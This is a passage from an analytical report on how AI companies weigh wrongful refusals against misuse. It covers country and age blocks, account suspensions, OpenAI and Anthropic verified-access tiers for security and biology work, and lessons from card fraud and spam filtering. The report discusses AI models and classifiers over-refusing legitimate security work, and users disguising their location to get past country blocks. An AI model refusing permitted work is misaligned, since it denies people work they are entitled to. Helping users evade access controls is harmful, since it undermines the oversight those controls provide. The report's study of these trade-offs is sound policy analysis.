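These cases probably make country blocks look less effective than they are. Anthropic can describe the researchers who got in, but it has no record of those who saw that their country wasn't supported and gave up. Some who gave up may have wanted help with dangerous work. Since disguising a location takes effort, the block probably deters casual users more than a state laboratory with a project to finish.

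Hiding a location is also weak evidence of bad intent, since anyone in a blocked country has to do it to use Claude. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. Some had notable potential for misuse, but most were ordinary civilian science. A researcher in one of those countries who obeyed the rule would not appear in that count, and would have had no help from Claude with a cancer study or a crop disease.

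## Blocking by account type, and access for verified users

A developer can also decide what to allow based on the account's age and past use, the owner's age, and whether it has verified the owner's identity. It can use these facts to restrict access, as when a chatbot company bars teenagers, or to restore it. For example, a penetration tester who proves what she does for a living can get exploit code that the public can't. Such verified access is the main remedy AI companies offer to people whose work their safeguards block.

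### Age limits

Character.AI, a company whose users chat with AI characters, ended open-ended chat for everyone under 18 in November 2025. Families had sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children. This broad block treats a 17-year-old who practises Spanish with a chatbot the same as one who has stopped talking to anyone else.

The company is trying to protect the person it blocks, so, as with Google's election block, bad intent isn't the problem. It could instead look for individual conversations that are going badly, but a child could die if it missed one.

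An age rule also needs a way to tell users' ages. If a company asks for a date of birth, it never misjudges an honest adult, but a 14-year-old can get past the question by lying. OpenAI instead tries to predict the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as how long an account has existed and what time of day its owner is active. When the prediction is uncertain, the account gets the version for under-18s. An adult who is given that version by mistake has to prove her age, for example with a selfie.

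A hypothetical service has a million users, 100,000 of them minors. Its system recognises 95% of the minors but also mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, so it restricts 95,000 minors and 45,000 adults. About a third of the people it restricts are adults. If a safeguard against poisoners had the same error rates, a far larger share of the people it restricted would be innocent, because poisoners are much rarer than minors.

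For most of those 45,000 adults, correcting the mistake takes a few minutes and a photo of their face. Anyone who doesn't want to provide the photo stays in the teenage version. OpenAI could misclassify fewer adults by treating uncertain cases as adults, but then more minors would get the adult version.

### New accounts

Anthropic's rule against editing Claude's earlier turns while keeping the record of its reasoning applied first to new API accounts. The company exempted existing accounts for the time being when Fable 5.1 came out.

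Restricting a technique only for new accounts makes sense even if new customers are no more dangerous than old ones, because the restriction does less damage to them. A developer who has used the technique for a year may have software that stops working without it, while someone who signed up yesterday can build around the restriction. Restricting new accounts also makes it harder for people who copy models to replace an account that Anthropic has banned.

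But anyone who already had an account could still use the technique, whatever they were using it for. A group that runs thousands of fraudulent accounts, as Moonshot AI did, probably has some old ones. Until Anthropic extends the rule to everyone, an honest start-up that signed up in September can't use the technique, while a competitor that signed up in August can.

### When flags add up

A wrong refusal normally affects one request, but if the company also counts flags against the account, several small mistakes can add up to a broader restriction. In Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI can respond to repeated flags by sending all of a user's requests to a weaker model, including those that have nothing to do with security.

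For the API, by contrast, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* explains that the company looks for suspicious activity on models it rates High or Critical for cybersecurity risk. If the activity passes a threshold, OpenAI temporarily revokes access to those models. A customer who wants access back before seven days have passed has to contact support.

How many people lose access depends partly on how the customer has set up its software. A company that sells a coding assistant can attach an identifier to each user's requests. OpenAI can then suspend only the user whose requests caused the trouble, after warnings and a human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. If 2,000 programmers use the assistant, OpenAI could be right about one of them and still lock out the other 1,999.

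OpenAI accepts that its checks will occasionally flag legitimate security work, and expects them to affect only a small portion of traffic. Requiring several flags before a suspension protects innocent users less than it seems to, because the classifier's mistakes aren't random. If they were, it would be unlikely to wrongly flag the same person five times in a week.

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of a security analyst's requests and 0.01% of a web designer's, and each sends 200 requests every working day. The designer gets about one false flag every ten weeks, while the analyst gets about ten a week. A limit of five flags a week would almost never affect the designer but would suspend the analyst nearly every week for legitimate work.

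The *Usage Policy* (2026) also gives Anthropic a lot of discretion. If the company suspects a violation, it can warn the user or throttle, limit, suspend or end their access.

Published figures show very little about how often these penalties are mistakes. Anthropic counts the accounts it bans, but that total doesn't show how many bans were mistakes. OpenAI's guide to its cybersecurity checks explains how to appeal but gives no number of suspensions, appeals or reversals.

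Even complete figures could understate a company's mistakes. Suppose a company suspends 100,000 accounts, 3,000 of the owners appeal, and 300 win. The company could report that it reversed only 0.3% of its suspensions, although 10% of appeals succeeded. If the owners who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the company made 10,000 mistakes. Appeal counts are even less informative for short suspensions, because users who will soon regain access have little reason to appeal.

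### OpenAI's programmes for security work

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026. It explained at the time that a request to "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a defender or an attacker, so it decided to find out more about the person asking.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives examples of how trusted access changed the model's responses. One prompt was a request for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 refused and offered a safer alternative, such as a tool that checks whether a site runs a vulnerable version. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to test it on.

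A second prompt was a request to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 refused, even with trusted access. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model that OpenAI was previewing with a smaller group, wrote a tool to do this and tested it on a local server.

The programme, now called Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to break-ins, and Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. In August, OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for the kind of advanced work Red is meant for, including developing exploit chains and bypassing login checks.

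| Access | Advanced security requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

A penetration tester who got through the checks for Blue would have gained almost nothing on these requests. OpenAI had removed the separate safeguards that screen requests, but GPT-5.6 Sol still refused because of its training. For Red, the company trained another model that refuses less. The test provides little evidence of Blue's value to someone cleaning up after a break-in, and a model can complete a request badly. Still, the test shows that a company can verify a user and leave most of the block in place.

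Blue now offers even less to people who want the newest models because, according to OpenAI, it loosens the safeguards on GPT-6 Sol and some older models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol. Individuals can apply only for Blue, so an independent researcher has to choose between the newest models with standard public safeguards and an older model with looser ones. OpenAI says it is working on extending Blue to Astra.

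To get Blue, an individual must be at least 18, pay for an eligible plan, verify their identity and buy a hardware security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI also turns off password sign-in and email recovery. These steps make it harder to steal an approved account, which is worth more to an attacker than an ordinary one. They can also permanently lock out a researcher who loses her keys.

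Red is open only to approved businesses, which go through stronger checks. GPT-6 Cyber, the first of these models that OpenAI rates as Critical, requires another approval and accepts requests only from internet addresses the customer has registered. None of these approvals allows users to test systems without permission or pass their access on to customers.

OpenAI takes a larger risk with each person it approves for Red, and it depends heavily on having judged the applicant correctly. One of its August examples was code that bypasses the prompts protecting passwords on a Mac and decrypts Chrome's cookies. A thief can use stolen cookies to enter someone's accounts without a password. Of the four set-ups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber provided the code.

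### Anthropic's three security tiers

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program had one level of access until October 2026 and now has three. *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes these levels in much more detail than OpenAI's public pages offer.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
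| Work it permits | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

To get Defense Access, an individual shows a government photo ID and may have to take a selfie. An organisation gives its registration number and confirms that it has basic protections for its accounts. Both describe the security work they do.

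A penetration testing firm that wants Red Team Access has to show more, such as an industry accreditation or a recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. A firm without such proof needs at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, and a recent test report, contract or client reference. It also has to run background checks and control the devices its staff use.

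A freelancer who works under her own name can't apply for Red Team Access, however many tests she has done. A new firm may have to wait until it is a year old. The CVE credit is a good way around that wait, because a firm can earn one by finding a flaw, without a famous client or a long history, and Anthropic can check it in a public record.

A testing firm with Red Team Access needs a separate approval before it can use Claude for clients, which takes about another week. Every tier of the access covers only work on the applicant's own systems and independent work such as bug bounties. Once approved for client work, the firm's staff must operate the model themselves and review anything they deliver, and the client can't send it prompts.

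A few weeks of paperwork may be a minor inconvenience for a firm that plans ahead, but it is a serious problem for a hospital that discovers a break-in on Friday evening and has never applied. Even with the two-day target for Defense Access, the hospital could wait until Sunday. Anthropic gives applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while they wait, and those it turns down can apply again after seven days.

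Some activities are prohibited at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, and anything for which the user states a malicious purpose. Approval doesn't loosen the biology safeguards. Anthropic also warns that its classifiers may still block some permitted work by verified users.

People can also get some of a strong model's benefits through a product built on it. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that customers on its Enterprise plans could use Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches. Claude Security now runs on Mythos 5.2. A company that only wants to find and fix flaws in its own code may not need a model that will write exploits on request.

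### Access for biologists

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is much more selective than Blue. It is for certain institutions that have service agreements with the company. Institutions apply through their account representative, and OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their planned work. If it approves them, its models give them more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still refuse anything associated with weapons. The company acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some researchers.

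Checking an institution's biosafety controls is reasonable because they directly affect the danger. A service agreement is weaker evidence because it mostly shows that the institution is a customer, though it may help OpenAI know whom it is dealing with. A small laboratory with excellent safety procedures but only an ordinary subscription doesn't meet the service agreement condition.

According to the trade publication R&D World, Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and in September the program was open by invitation only to selected US organisations. It now takes applications for Mythos 5.2. Security applicants can read exactly which documents to prepare, but Anthropic's page on the model doesn't list what a biologist has to prove.

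Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* describes a discounted subscription plan for research teams, which gives some idea of whom the company finds easy to verify. The applicant must be a principal investigator (the head of a research group) or equivalent at an academic or nonprofit institution, and can then add the rest of the lab. The plan does not loosen safeguards, but if a trusted access programme used the same test, a university professor could qualify quickly, while a biologist at a two-person start-up could not qualify at all.

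Anthropic also appears to have opened access to organisations outside the United States. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it offered the model to a set of US organisations and planned to add international partners later, according to the technology site tbreak. The current security programme includes both Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, and its rules don't restrict applicants to the United States. The programme accepts national identity cards, and testing firms can qualify through CHECK, a British government scheme, which suggests that British firms can apply.

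The rules for biologists are less clear. Anthropic's current page on Mythos mentions no US-only rule for them, but it doesn't say that foreign laboratories are eligible. The US government is also still involved in the security programme, where it reviews every application for Specialized Access with Anthropic. A foreign power company might therefore find that tier harder to get, even without a formal rule against it.

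### What verification can and can't prove

Verification gives the company evidence about authorisation that the text of a request can't provide. In the earlier example, 99 penetration testers and one criminal all send the same request for an exploit. If 80 of the testers apply for verification and pass, while the criminal has a 1% chance of getting through, the chance that a request comes from a criminal falls from 1 in 100 among all users to about 1 in 8,000 among verified users.

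The company can safely answer far more people, but those who remain unverified now look riskier. They are 19 testers and, almost certainly, the criminal, so the chance of harm in that group rises from 1% to about 5%, even though the 19 testers have done nothing new. Some of them may lack a certificate, and others may never have heard of the programme.

This can lead a company to refuse people it used to serve. If it thinks a miss is 50 times as bad as a wrong refusal, its threshold for refusing is about 2%. Before verification, it would have answered all 100 requests. Afterwards, it should refuse the unverified group. By its own count this is worthwhile, because 19 wrong refusals avoid nearly all of a loss worth 50. But the harm falls on the 19 testers, and the company may not notice them among the 80 it has satisfied.

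Verification also takes time for the people who pass. A tester who loses two hours a week to wrong refusals will recover the time spent applying within a few weeks. A nurse who gets one wrong refusal a year won't, so she will probably put up with it even if she qualifies for access. Trusted access therefore mostly helps people who run into the safeguards often.

Proof of someone's job doesn't show that a particular piece of work is legitimate. A company can verify that a user is a penetration tester without learning whether a hospital hired her to attack its login server. OpenAI tells developers that approval doesn't set the scope of an engagement, and advises them to check each sensitive action against what the system's owner has authorised. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves every test in advance.

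Such a promise is still only text, but it is better evidence than the same words from an anonymous account because it comes from an identified organisation that could lose its access or end up in court. It is much less useful against a tester who misuses her employer's access, or a thief who has taken over her account. Limits on the number of users and rules about security keys reduce those dangers, but small organisations will usually find these requirements harder to meet than banks do.

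### Matching the checks to the danger

In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, published *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a scheme for deciding how much proof to demand from users. The framework covers specialised models trained on biological data, such as those that design proteins, rather than general chatbots. Under *managed access*, only users who have passed some check can use the riskier tools.

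The checks depend on how dangerous the tool is and how much access the user gets. Someone who downloads a full model can remove its safeguards and pass it on. If the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets users send requests to it, the developer can monitor those users and cut them off. Carter and Butchello therefore ask less of users who have only this hosted access.

| Risk of the tool | Example | Hosted access | Full model |
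|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| Low | General model of proteins or genomes, not tested in a laboratory | Anyone | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation |
| Medium | Designs gene therapy viruses that evade existing immunity | Identified users with a legitimate affiliation | The same, plus a reason to use the tool |
| High | Trained on dangerous pathogens and tested against new laboratory data | The same, plus a reason to use the tool | The same, plus a specific project |

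For the lightest check, the developer might confirm an email address and an affiliation. To establish that a user has a reason for access, it might look at an identity document and then at publications, conference appearances or the employer's mission. For a specific project, it could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows about the work. DNA manufacturers already run similar checks when a customer orders a sequence that resembles a pathogen's, and Carter and Butchello note that those checks go further than the strictest level they describe.

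OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models only as hosted services, so the third column is the relevant comparison for their programmes. Even for the most dangerous tools, the requirements in that column are an identity, an affiliation and a reason, not a project plan or a contract. The companies may have grounds to ask for more, because a general model can guide a novice through many steps of a project, while a protein model performs only one. But the comparison does not support OpenAI's requirement that an institution already have a service agreement.

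Carter and Butchello give fair access the same weight as security, and they warn that tests of legitimacy often work against people at newer, poorer or less conventional organisations, especially in the Global South. Their evidence comes from interviews with specialists and the experience of DNA manufacturers, and they don't count how many legitimate applicants such tests turn away. The mechanism is still plausible, because a virologist at a new institute in Malawi may have no publications under the institute's name and an email address the developer has never seen, while a careless researcher at a famous university would easily pass checks on both.

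OpenAI's published criteria add to this problem. Besides identity and intended use, OpenAI considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. That is a sensible way to allocate scarce access, because a firm that protects a thousand hospitals can do more good with a powerful model than the only technician at one clinic. But it measures the applicant's importance rather than the chance that they will do harm, so the technician may rank below the firm despite being just as trustworthy.

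Carter and Butchello propose that developers accept a reasonable explanation when the usual evidence is missing, and one of their interviewees wanted a human rather than an automated check to make the decision. They also suggest shared platforms that would vet users for many tools, since a small university lab can't keep a team of reviewers for every model it releases.

Anthropic and OpenAI can afford reviewers, but judging each applicant still takes time. A program can check an email address in a second, but a person has to read the virologist's explanation, look up her institute and perhaps call her. Anthropic is already missing its two-week target for Red Team Access because so many firms have applied.

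## Evidence from payment fraud

Banks had to choose between broad blocks and targeted detection long before AI companies did. A bank decides almost instantly whether to approve a card payment, and if it approves a fraudulent one, the cardholder usually complains. Researchers working with a bank can therefore count both the fraudulent payments it approves and the legitimate ones it blocks in real use, and estimate the cost of each kind of mistake. AI companies have not done this publicly.

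### From fixed rules to a card's own history

The fraud systems of the late 1990s mostly relied on rules written by experts. Under a typical rule, the bank blocked a payment or asked the cardholder to confirm it if the payment was above a certain amount or came from a foreign country. These rules are broad blocks, and anyone can trigger one by buying a sofa or going on holiday abroad.

Where a payment is going still helps predict fraud. According to the *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025) by the EU's banking regulator (EBA) and the euro area's central bank (ECB), card fraud rates in 2024 were about 17 times higher for payments outside the European Economic Area than for domestic ones. But fraud made up only 0.033% of the value of all card payments. Even at 17 times that rate, more than 99% of the money would go to legitimate purchases, so a bank that refused every card payment outside the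 area would mostly be refusing travellers and online shoppers.

The regulators suggest that the gap may exist because European rules require an extra identity check on many payments, such as a code sent to the payer's phone, while sellers elsewhere often don't use this check. For an honest traveller, entering a code is a much smaller nuisance than losing the purchase.

Later systems gave each payment a score, at first using only facts about the payment itself and then also the card's past use. A fixed rule about night-time purchases would treat every €300 coat bought online at 3 a.m. the same way. With the card's history, the purchase looks normal if the owner is a nurse who works nights and often shops at that hour, but suspicious if the owner has only ever used the card at lunchtime.

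*A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (Wickramanayake, Kapugama Geeganage and colleagues, 2020) reports the argument that, because thieves keep changing their methods, it is easier to learn how a particular cardholder normally behaves than to find something all frauds have in common. This approach works less well against a thief who knows enough about the owner to shop as the owner would, and a new card has no history to compare with.

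### BBVA's false positives

In *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction*, Wedge, Kanter and colleagues (2017) measured how much a card's history helps predict fraud. The researchers, from MIT and the Spanish bank BBVA, had three years of records covering about 900 million transactions. Their software generated 236 measurements for each purchase, including the card's average spending and the number of countries where its owner had used it. They trained a model to turn these into a fraud score.

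They then tested the model on 1.852 million transactions it had not seen. BBVA's existing system wrongly flagged 289,124 legitimate purchases and missed 4,741 frauds. The new model wrongly flagged 133,254 purchases, 54% fewer, and missed 4,729 frauds.

The result is nearly ten years old, and it doesn't show what a bank gains by replacing fixed rules, because BBVA was already using machine learning. Its existing system scored each transaction without the card's history. Some of the new model's improvement may have come from a better algorithm, so the researchers trained the same kind of model without the history. With both versions set to catch about 89% of frauds, the one without history wrongly flagged 162,302 purchases and the one with it wrongly flagged 53,592.

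(The 53,592 is lower than the 133,254 above because the researchers tried two thresholds for the new model.)

Every card in the test had been used for fraud at least once. About 2.3% of transactions on these cards were fraudulent, compared with about 0.014% in the whole dataset. The existing system flagged about 16% of the legitimate purchases in the test, but the rate for BBVA's customers in general was probably very different. The test is therefore better evidence of which system is more accurate than of how often either one makes mistakes.

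### What the bank leaves out

When a bank wrongly declines a €100 purchase, the shopper may try again, use another bank's card or give up. Wedge and colleagues assumed that the bank loses its 1.75% fee on half of these purchases. A false positive therefore costs the bank 0.875% of the purchase on average, or 87.5 cents in this case. They counted the full value of a missed fraud as a loss because they assumed that the bank refunds the customer. By the threshold formula, a bank with these costs should decline any purchase that is more than about 0.9% likely to be fraudulent.

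The researchers estimated the cost of the existing system's false positives at €319,422. Dividing that by 0.875% gives about €36.5 million of legitimate purchases flagged as fraud. The €319,422 doesn't include any harm to a customer who couldn't pay a hotel bill or a shop that lost a sale.

The new model's two thresholds show how much this omission can matter. The researchers set the *plain threshold* to catch about 89% of frauds, whatever their size, with as few false positives as possible. It missed only slightly more frauds than BBVA's system, but the ones it missed were much larger. The researchers therefore tried an *amount-weighted threshold*, which flags a purchase based on its score multiplied by its amount.

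| System | Legitimate purchases flagged | Value of those purchases | Cost of false positives to the bank | Missed fraud | Bank's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €36.5 million | €319,422 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
| New model, plain threshold | 53,592 | €4.5 million | €39,342 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, amount-weighted threshold | 133,254 | €21.0 million | €183,503 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

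The third column is calculated from the study's tables, and the other figures are the study's own. The bank prefers the amount-weighted threshold, which costs it about €423,000 less than the plain one.

The better threshold can change when costs to customers and shops are counted too. The figures below are also calculated from the tables. The amount-weighted threshold lets through about €567,000 less fraud than the plain one but wrongly flags about €16.5 million more in purchases, which is about 3.4 cents less fraud for each extra euro wrongly flagged. If each wrongly blocked euro costs the bank, customers and shops more than that in total, including the bank's 0.875 cents, the plain threshold is better. At 5 cents, for example, the plain threshold would cost about €864,000 in total, against €1.12 million for the amount-weighted one.

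The extra flagged purchases averaged about €207, so 3.4 cents per euro comes to about €7 each. A shop that loses a €207 sale could easily lose more than €7 in profit, while a customer who only has to confirm the purchase by text message probably loses less than that. So the right threshold depends heavily on what the bank does after it flags a purchase, which the study didn't test.

The 3.4 cents also applies only to these fraud-hit cards. Fraud was about 170 times rarer in the whole dataset. If both thresholds kept their error rates across all cards, the break-even cost would fall to about 0.02 cents per euro. The bank would then prefer the plain threshold too, because its own cost of 0.875 cents would exceed that. The error rates would probably differ on ordinary cards, but a bank that tuned its system only on victims' cards could block far too many purchases on other cards.

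Weighting by amount also gives too little weight to test purchases. According to Wickramanayake and colleagues, thieves may try a stolen card on one or two of these before making larger purchases. A method that weights only by amount almost ignores a €2 purchase, even if the thief is about to spend €2,000. Some researchers therefore set the cost of a missed fraud at the card's available credit. But the same survey shows that the cost assigned to a false positive is usually that of investigating it or contacting the cardholder, which again leaves out most of the customer's loss.

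### Why estimates of false declines disagree

The payments industry calls a wrongly refused purchase a *false decline*. Wedge and colleagues quote an estimate from the research firm Javelin that false declines block $118 billion in sales, while real card fraud costs $9 billion.

This comparison makes fraud filters look worse than they are. A shop that loses a $100 sale still has the goods, and the customer may buy them with another card, so the loss is much less than $100. The $9 billion also counts only the fraud that got past the filters. A filter that stopped nearly all fraud would make that number very small, so the ratio would look very bad even if the filter were worth having.

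Other estimates differ widely. ATM Marketplace reported that false declines cost $264 billion in US card transactions in 2016. A blog post by the payments company Trustly, *false declines the checkout threat*, cites Checkout.com's figure of $50.7 billion in 2022 for the US, the UK, France and Germany combined. The two figures probably measure different things, since false declines are unlikely to have fallen by four-fifths in six years, especially as Checkout.com thinks they more than doubled after 2019.

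Some counts of false declines may include payments that failed for reasons unrelated to fraud. PYMNTS reports that 11% of US firms' online payments fail, which could include expired cards and empty accounts. Finextra's *Are false declines costing you more than actual fraud?* attributes to the payments company Worldpay a claim that 11% of US online transactions are falsely declined. The match may be a coincidence, but someone could easily repeat the first figure as if it were the second.

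Estimates of how many people are affected also vary. Wedge and colleagues wrote that roughly one in six customers had a valid transaction declined in the past year, while Javelin Strategy's *Addressing the Threat of False Positive Declines* put the figure for 2017 at one in 15 consumers.

Many of these numbers come from companies that sell payment or anti-fraud services, so they have a reason to prefer large ones. One such company, Chargebacks911, says filters can block 75 times as much legitimate revenue as fraud, according to Crowdfund Insider's *False Declines Costing Merchants More than Fraud, Report Claims* (2025). BPC, another vendor, estimates in *Banks losing $160,000 a year* (2026) that false declines cost the average card issuer only $160,000 a year. BPC's number is so small because it counts the issuer's lost fees. A shop that counted lost sales would get a much larger number from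 the same declines.

A false decline may cost a bank more than lost fees, because customers can stop using the card. American Banker's *Consumers have little patience for false card declines* reports research by Fiserv, another vendor, which found 20% fewer active cards among those with at least two false declines. The BBVA study left this out, although its researchers planned to look at customer retention next. It also left out the customers a bank can lose when it misses a fraud, on top of the refund. In a study of 422,953 customers of a US bank, a researcher at Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business found that fraud victims tend to close their accounts if the bank can't tell them who was responsible.

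### Who has to pay for a missed fraud

BBVA's researchers assumed that the bank refunds every fraud, but banks often don't. The EBA and ECB report that customers bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024 and about 85% of losses on bank transfers. Customers' share of card losses ranged from 12% to above 87%, depending on the country. The regulators think some countries may interpret the refund rules too narrowly, for example by treating any payment that passed the extra identity check as one the customer authorised.

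Transfers are harder to refund fairly because customers often send the money themselves. More than half of transfer fraud, by value, involved someone manipulating the payer. An identity check can stop a thief who has only a card number, but it does little to protect a customer who passes it while following a scammer's instructions.

The Federal Reserve's *2023 Interchange Fee Revenue, Covered Issuer Costs*, a survey of larger US debit card issuers, found that the issuers absorbed 59.8% of fraud losses in 2011 and 28.3% in 2023. Merchants absorbed about half of the losses in 2023, and cardholders absorbed 21.8%, up from under 2%.

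Total fraud more than doubled over the same period, from $7.80 to $17.63 per $10,000 spent. Issuers' own losses, calculated from the two sets of figures, rose only from about $4.70 per $10,000 in 2011 to $5.00 in 2023. Almost all of the increase fell on merchants and cardholders, so issuers' losses gave them little extra reason to stop it. Fumiko Hayashi of the Kansas City Fed cites research finding that financially vulnerable people are more likely to suffer fraud and to bear the loss.

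The share of fraud losses that banks pay also affects how many honest purchases they block. In the BBVA study, the amount-weighted threshold adds about €144,000 to the bank's cost of false positives and saves €567,000 in fraud. If the bank paid for only a quarter of missed fraud, the amount-weighted threshold would save it about €142,000 in fraud, and the plain threshold would become slightly cheaper. With the plain threshold, the bank would wrongly flag about 80,000 fewer purchases.

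European law is moving towards larger refunds. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Payment services* (2026) describes a customer of a Polish bank who was selling something online. A supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of her bank's website, where she entered her login details, and the thief took about €700. The bank refused to refund her because it thought she had been grossly negligent. The court ruled in October 2026 that a bank must refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, even if it suspects gross negligence. The bank can then try to recover the money from the customer, but it must prove the negligence. The only exception is when the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports them to the authorities.

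The ruling treats who pays first and who finally bears the loss as separate questions. A customer in her position should no longer have to go without the money or sue the bank while the two sides argue about fault.

A new EU regulation would extend refunds to some payments that customers make themselves. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), a bank would have to refund a consumer who paid a fraudster posing as that bank. The consumer would have to report the fraud promptly to the bank and the police. The bank would then have 15 business days to pay or justify a refusal, and could refuse only with good reason to suspect fraud or gross negligence. The rule wouldn't cover someone who pays a fraudster posing as a relative or a police officer.

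A committee of the European Parliament approved the regulation on 1 December 2026. The final vote is due on 14 December, and the refund rule would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force.

Neither the ruling nor the new refund rule compensates customers when a bank blocks a legitimate payment. Banks will therefore have more reason to stop suspicious transfers and no matching reason to let legitimate ones through. The regulation also includes a narrower safeguard. When customers raise their spending limit by app or phone, the higher limit takes effect after four hours by default. This delay prevents a scammer from emptying the account at once, and it usually holds up an honest customer for only a few hours.

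### Closing and freezing accounts

Banks also refuse or close whole categories of account to avoid handling criminal money, a practice called *de-risking*. It often affects money-transfer firms and charities that work in war zones. Suppose a small firm that sends migrants' wages to Somalia earns a bank £5,000 a year in fees, while proper checks on its transfers would cost £8,000. The bank is better off closing the account, even if it thinks the firm is almost certainly honest.

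Regulators have objected to blanket account closures. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body that sets standards against money laundering, said in 2014 that banks should end customer relationships case by case, when they can't manage the risk, instead of dropping entire classes of customer. It also worried that closures would push payments into channels with less oversight. The EBA took a similar position in 2022 and warned that blanket closures can be a sign of poor risk management. But the checks still cost £8,000, and a bank that has to keep the firm as a customer may raise its fees.

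Thailand tried a different kind of broad block in 2025, based on the path of stolen money. Investigators there trace the money through *mule accounts*, which criminals use to move it. According to Khaosod English's *Thai Authorities Scramble to Fix Scammer Crackdown Gone Wrong* (2025), the authorities froze every account the money had reached, including those of shop owners and street vendors. A vendor could lose access to her savings because a thief bought a bowl of noodles from her with stolen money.

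The freezes also affected people whose accounts still worked. Long queues formed at cash machines because people feared their accounts would be frozen next. The Bank of Thailand later blamed this fear for unusually high cash withdrawals that September, according to Thairath's *Bank of Thailand Explains Unusual Cash Withdrawals in September 2025* (2026), and many merchants began taking more cash. The freezes therefore probably moved some honest trade out of the system where banks can look for fraud.

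The Nation Thailand's *Thai Banks Pledge Urgent Action to Unblock Accounts Amid Fraudulent Transfer Crisis* (2025) reports that Thai banks responded by promising to hold only the suspect sum and to clear innocent customers within four hours to one working day, instead of three to seven days. Under that rule, the vendor would go without the price of the noodles for a day but keep access to her savings. These changes would reduce the harm even if the banks got no better at recognising thieves.

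### Where the comparison with AI fails

Fraud is common enough for banks to learn from their mistakes. BBVA's researchers were able to match 111,897 frauds to individual transactions, mostly because someone had noticed the missing money and reported it. An AI company gets no such report when its model helps a poisoner. The company may never find out, or it may find out after people have died and be unable to tell which answer mattered.

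When a card is stolen, the bank can ask the owner whether a purchase is genuine. It can also compare the purchase with the card's history, because the thief behaves differently from the owner. An AI company can use an account's history in the same way to spot a stolen account. But if the account's owner is the person planning an attack, asking him for confirmation is useless, and a long record of ordinary questions may only make him look safe.

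Losses from fraud can also be measured in money. The frauds that BBVA's existing system missed averaged about €26 each, and a card's balance or credit limit usually caps what a thief can take. The researchers could therefore calculate the total cost in euros of each threshold and pick the cheaper one. But the harm from missed AI misuse may come almost entirely from one catastrophe that hasn't happened, so an average over past cases could be badly wrong.

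Finally, a bank can refund victims of fraud. An EU bank normally has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. If fraud rises after the bank loosens its threshold, it can pay the refunds and tighten the threshold again. An AI company can also reverse a wrongful refusal, but if it wrongly allows a request that leads to a fatal poisoning, it can't undo the death.

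## Evidence from spam filters and IP blocklists

Email providers also use both targeted and broad blocking. A *content filter* scans each message and estimates how likely it is to be spam. A *blocklist* contains IP addresses or whole networks that have sent spam or attacked other computers, and a provider can use it to reject everything from them.

If a hospital in Lisbon emails a job offer to a nurse in Boston, a content filter might misclassify it as spam because it mentions money and asks for a quick reply. A blocklist checks the sender's IP address instead of the wording. If a criminal took over one of the hospital's computers last week and sent spam from it, the nurse's provider may reject the offer along with the hospital's other mail. Providers still like blocklists because looking up an IP address takes little computing power.

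### The price of a lost email

*A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, 1998) describes a content filter trained on a year of one person's mail and tested on the 222 messages that arrived the following week. The filter classified a message as junk only if the estimated probability was above 99.9%, because losing a real message is much worse than seeing an advertisement. It caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and wrongly blocked 3 of the 177 legitimate ones.

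Under the threshold rule, a 99.9% threshold implies that losing one legitimate message is as bad as missing 999 spam messages. The three lost messages would therefore far outweigh the 36 spam messages caught, and the user would have been better off with no filter. The researchers still thought the filter was practical because one of the lost messages was spam that somebody had forwarded and the other two were news stories the user didn't much care about. That is a fair defence of one week's results, but the filter could not detect that those messages were unimportant.

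Two years later, Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues argued in *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail* that the right threshold depends on what happens to blocked mail. They set the threshold at λ / (1 + λ), where λ (lambda) is the number of missed spam messages that are as bad as one wrongly blocked message.

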